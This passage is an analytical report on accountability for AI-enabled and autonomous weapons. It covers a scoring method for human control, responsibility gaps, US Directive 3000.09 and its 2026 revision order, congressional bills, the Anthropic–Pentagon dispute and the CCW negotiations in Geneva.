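The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that chance is 85%, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues scored 11 cyber operations, including the 2017 NotPetya attack, that governments or security companies have attributed to states. All 11 failed, with scores from 0.19 to 0.66. An imaginary defensive system with good documentation, outside review and a stop switch scored 0.91.

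Nayak and colleagues found no published study that asked experts to weight these five dimensions, and they call the 0.30 weight for override "a design choice". The pass mark also depends on the assumption that military advantage must be at least 15 times the expected harm, a ratio no court has adopted. They outline a panel of 8 to 15 experts who could set better weights, but they have not convened it.

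The weights matter little for the 11 failures, because each operation scored below the minimum on every dimension. They matter more near the pass mark. When three copies of a language model scored the same cases independently, they gave the imaginary system failing scores of 0.80 to 0.82. The copies agreed closely, but they probably share the same biases, much as two Patriot batteries with the same equipment could report the same false missile. Nayak and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether any usable system would pass.

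The paper's treatment of secrecy is a mistake. It gives the lowest score to any dimension that public reports don't cover, and describes this as working against its finding that states lack control. This actually favours that finding, because a well-controlled operation with no public documentation would be scored as if it were uncontrolled.

A weighted total can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks on four dimensions but only 0.60 for override would pass with a total of 0.88. Nayak and colleagues therefore require a separate minimum on each dimension.

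Even with those minimums, the method would miss the problem in the bomb example. Nayak and colleagues designed it for cyber weapons, but suppose someone used it on the strike-planning software. The developers have documented how the software substitutes bombs, staff have listed every target, the officer can cancel until the aircraft arrives hours later, and an outside body can read the logs. The software would score 1.00. The method measures whether the state understands the system in general, but not whether the person approving a strike knows what is in the plan. A sixth dimension could measure this by having testers change some plans just before approval and count how many changes officers notice.

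### When the operator could not have known

It would be harsh to blame the officer who pressed the button for a substitution the screen concealed. It would be less harsh if the screen had shown the new bomb in small type, the officer's training had covered substitutions and there had been an hour to look. Leah West's *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* suggests a similar standard, under which commanders and operators make conscious decisions informed by the system's function, their training, the target and its surroundings, and the law. They can only meet this standard if someone has given them the training and the information.

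Operators often get the blame for accidents even when they had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such operators a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but an operator who absorbs the blame can protect the technology and the organisation behind it. The collision of the USS John S. McCain partly fits this description, because the Navy prosecuted a chief petty officer who had received hardly any instruction on the steering system. But operators can also be at fault. Investigators found that the captain of the USS Gettysburg made the wrong decision even given the information he had.

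If the operator isn't to blame, perhaps nobody is. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict their behavior and their users can't fully control it. Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in 2007. Sparrow found that it would be unfair to hold the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

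Lawyers discuss a narrow form of the accountability gap, which is the difficulty of convicting anyone of a war crime when the people involved had little control over the weapon. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes an objection by the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who compares the weapon's errors with human ones. The comparison has some force, because a pilot who bombs a school after an honest and reasonable mistake may not be guilty of a crime either. But the gap is still harmful, because software can repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets.

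Others deny that there is a gap in responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues argue that people always make a chain of decisions before a weapon is used, so a chain of responsibility always exists. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, adds that software carries out decision processes that people defined. This is truer of written rules than of learned models. Khachatryan, writing about targeting algorithms, also insists that responsibility must stay with people, including commanders.

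These replies work well for the bomb example. A designer let an approval remain valid after the weapon changed, and somebody accepted the software without testing for this. Both could have prevented the deaths with ordinary care.

Rules for holding people responsible work less well when everyone has been careful. Suppose that developers test a targeting program thoroughly and report that 1% of its targets are wrong, a commander has good reasons to accept that rate, and the operators follow a sound procedure. Everyone could foresee that about ten of every 1,000 targets would be wrong, but nobody could tell which. The commander is answerable for accepting the rate and should have to justify it, but that is different from having knowingly killed a particular family. GIGA, a German research institute, warns that when responsibility is spread over commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers,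 none of them understands or controls enough to be legally culpable.

Existing law on commanders only partly fills this gap. Jenks and Roff (2022) explain in *AI Enabled Weapons* that commanders can be criminally liable for foreseeable violations by their subordinates, even without evidence that they shared the subordinates' guilty state of mind. Jenks and Roff think this doctrine will have to change for AI weapons. One difficulty is that it presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" so that commanders answer for them. *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, warns against using "command responsibility" in ways that depart from its meaning in criminal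 law. The warning seems sensible, because calling a program a subordinate suggests that a commander can discipline it or rely on its conscience.

On Trabucco's account, commanders should see that units test the weapon and train with it, set its limits, monitor it in use and, where necessary, get a new legal review after a substantial change. They need to know when the weapon is likely to fail, but they don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bomb. A commander who never asked whether the software could change an approved plan would have neglected the duty to know how the weapon might fail, but one who asked and received a false assurance from the developer would have a much better defence.

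A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Nayak and colleagues note that international rules on state responsibility treat the acts of a state's armed forces as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried them out. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for the harm their autonomous weapons cause without proof that anyone intended it. This could compensate the family's relatives, though it would not punish a careless designer.

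Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty rule that would hold states responsible for their autonomous cyber weapons. A state would be exempt if its system had passed the paper's test for human control and then caused harm by acting outside its programmed limits. That would excuse states for some of the worst malfunctions based on a test score whose weights have no empirical basis.

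## What do the rules require now?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The laws of war apply to them, as to any weapon, but don't specify what a screen should show or how an operator should be able to stop an attack. The United States has a policy on these points, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. In 2026 President Trump ordered a revision, committees in both houses of Congress drafted new requirements, and governments argued in Geneva over whether to negotiate a treaty.

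One way to compare these rules is to apply them to the earlier example, in which an officer approved a strike near an occupied house without noticing that software had just replaced the 250-pound bomb with a 2,000-pound one. To deal with this problem, a rule would have to either prevent the substitution or make sure the officer noticed it.

### What the directive requires

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get approval for autonomous weapons.

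Its other requirements are more specific. Testers must try each system under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. The armed services must certify that operators have completed their training. The display must be easy for a trained operator to understand. It must clearly show the system's status, which actions the operator must take, and which the system will take by itself. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

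The display rule could prevent some mode confusion. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, a screen that met this rule might have warned the Patriot tactical director in 2003 that a launcher would fire by itself once it was ready. But the directive doesn't specify how noticeable the information must be. The USS John S. McCain's screens showed which station controlled the steering, but the text was small and the crew overlooked it. A weapons display that showed the name of a substituted bomb in equally small text would arguably comply with the rule.

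The directive also requires testers to check updates made after a system's first operational tests. They must confirm that the changes haven't weakened its critical safety features, and must look for any new "operating states". If an update changes how the system moves from one state to another, they may have to test the whole system again. This should help with unexpected mode changes, but testers who look only at modes and safety features may miss the effects of new data. For example, correcting the estimated chance that a weapon will kill its target can reverse the software's pairings of weapons and targets without changing the program or its modes.

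Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into service. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those it was approved for. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

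The defensive exemption probably covers the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot. One argument for the exemption is that armed forces have used such weapons for decades and a crew may have only seconds to respond. But Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 while defending troops, so a weapon's defensive purpose doesn't make it safe. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing, training and displays.

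### Why advice largely falls outside

The directive covers recommendations that a weapon system makes as part of its own operation, such as the "recommend engage" display of the Ship Self-Defense System, but it doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". A separate planning program such as Maven has no weapon of its own and gives a plan to people, who then order an aircraft or a battery to attack, so the directive largely doesn't cover it.

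The directive requires designers to minimise "unintended engagements", which include unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the commander intended. In the bomb example, the death of the family next door fits that definition. But the bomb hit the right building and exploded as designed. The fault was in the planning software, which the duty doesn't cover.

Other Pentagon rules, including its AI principles and its September 2026 instruction on software, do apply to planning software. People following these rules might notice a program that often proposes unworkable plans. They could easily miss the substitution, because a 2,000-pound bomb would destroy the weapons store and so count as a success by many performance measures.

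### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which aims to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It also called for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days.

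The deadline for revising the directive was in early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it.

Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update to the current directive could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which the current one barely covers. He also raised the possibility that an enemy might trick a hastily built system into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel American forces.

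Others see less danger in a revision. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, expects the military to keep insisting on reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in reliable weapons but don't always get them, as with Patriot in 2003.

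The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance staff follow when choosing what to strike. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), from a Russian news site with state funding, relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the new doctrine gives AI a more important role in future. This could mean that software finds more possible targets for people to check, or that people check fewer of them. Only the second would directly reduce the chance that someone notices a substituted bomb.

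### Who may change a model

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

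NSPM-11 took the Pentagon's side on the general question. It tells agencies to use contract clauses that stop any company or adversary from blocking the use of an AI system, or from disabling, degrading or "materially modify[ing]" it. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

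The dispute is about whether a supplier may forbid certain uses in its contract, and whether it may alter or switch off a model that the military is already using. The Pentagon's argument is stronger on the second question, because a commander can't plan around a model that may stop working or change overnight.

Under the memorandum's clauses, a supplier should not be able to replace a model on its own server without permission, which would remove one way a recommendation could change without the operator knowing. But the military could still install a new model without telling the officers who rely on it. The clauses might also stop a supplier from quickly disabling a model that had started labeling ambulances as missile launchers. A contract could instead require the supplier to report such faults at once, and require the military to test each new version and tell its users what had changed.

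### The House and Senate bills

Congress sets many military policies through an annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 bill on 5 June 2026, and the Senate committee finished its version on 10 June. Liang describes the House version as less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon, but it covers recommendation software more explicitly.

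| | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Tells the Pentagon to update its directive | Writes requirements into law |
| Advice from software | Names operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations | Forbids using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Stopping a system | Leaves most details to the Pentagon | Requires human supervision, a way to intervene and a fallback to manual control |
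| Records | Leaves most details to the Pentagon | Requires records of target selection data and logic, and a collection of reports on failures and near misses |

The House text covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The text would cover the software in the bomb example. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls it a "big change". He says members of a conventional planning staff have different expertise and check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired general, supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improves.

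The House text would apply the Pentagon's guidelines to the planning software, but it would not settle what they should require when a change is made just before approval. If the Senate's records covered weapon choices as well as targets, an investigator could later see when the bomb changed, but the officer would need that information before approving the strike. Reports of near misses could prevent some later deaths, because an officer who caught a substitution in time could warn the program's other users.

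The Senate text relies heavily on DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to ensure that systems work under realistic conditions. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee also wants a study of whether using AI erodes soldiers' skills. Reviewers need those skills to recognise a bad plan. The text would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

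Combining the House bill's scope with the Senate bill's requirements would cover more than either bill does alone. A more direct rule would still be to limit each approval to the target and weapon the officer reviewed, and have it lapse if either changes. This would be practical for a planned strike, but for a ship under missile attack, Congress would have to let crews approve a range of weapons in advance.

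Neither bill had become law by early December. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering additions to the defence bill on 3 December. It is unclear how much of either committee's text on autonomy will survive.

### The draft rules in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It has five protocols, each with rules for a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

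An expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible rules for autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time, and provide understandable displays.

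One clause comes close to addressing the problem of unseen changes. Under it, states should ensure that the system can't "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. For example, a drone sent to attack tanks in a one-kilometre square for ten minutes could not, on its own, add trucks to its targets or extend its search to an hour.

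The clause has three limits. First, it covers only changes the system makes itself, so an engineer could still load a new table of kill chances without the crew knowing. Second, "significantly" is hard to apply to software that switches its choice at a threshold, because a tiny change in the data can reverse the result. Third, the Geneva draft, like the US directive, applies only to autonomous weapons, so it would not cover the software in the bomb example, which waits for the officer.

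The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supported a later draft from July 2026 as a basis for negotiations but wanted additional rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can change status after a weapon has selected them. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to normal service before the weapon strikes it. A warship is much less likely to become a civilian object during an attack.

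The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch argues in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understates the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

American and Russian negotiators reportedly weakened the text at the end. Huxiu's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026), a blog post that a Chinese news site republished, says that each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session lasting some 15 hours. The negotiators reportedly removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation, for ethical considerations, and for human review of targets AI had identified. The post dates the final day to 5 September, a day later than the chair did, but its broad claim is plausible. Earlier drafts mentioned predictability and ethics,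 and the meeting record from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists no formal session on the last morning, which would have left time for private bargaining.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

A review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees proposed 15 days a year and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

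Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, reported its count of supportive states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, describes those 98 states more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank:

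1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
4. During the night, treaty supporters accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
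5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

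The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether to make it legally binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", since consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The result keeps the talks going but gives Russia and the United States another chance to block a binding text in 2028.

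### The arguments over a treaty

Treaty supporters argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war to govern human decisions, and that autonomous weapons are already in use while the talks continue. Russia says that existing law is enough and that any rules must take account of states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary standards, according to Jurist.

Existing law covers part of the bomb example. Attackers must take precautions to reduce harm to civilians, including in their choice of weapon, as the officer tried to do. The law doesn't explicitly require the software's designer to preserve the officer's choice or draw attention to a change. Supporters of a specific rule are right that it could add something, but the drafts so far would not cover this software.

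States might adopt a voluntary standard with the same rule years sooner than a treaty, but it would be easier to abandon. The US directive is a detailed policy that the government imposed on itself, and a single presidential memorandum ordered its revision within 90 days. A treaty would be harder to change, but governments would still struggle to check compliance because they can't inspect the software in each other's weapons.

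Løvold concludes that states wanting strong rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this by negotiating separate treaties that didn't need every major military power to agree. An ICRC adviser quoted by Huxiu argues that these treaties influenced even countries that never joined. A mine ban is easier to extend to such countries because outsiders can find, recognise and photograph a mine. If a state's software changed a target without the operator knowing, outsiders might see only the damage.
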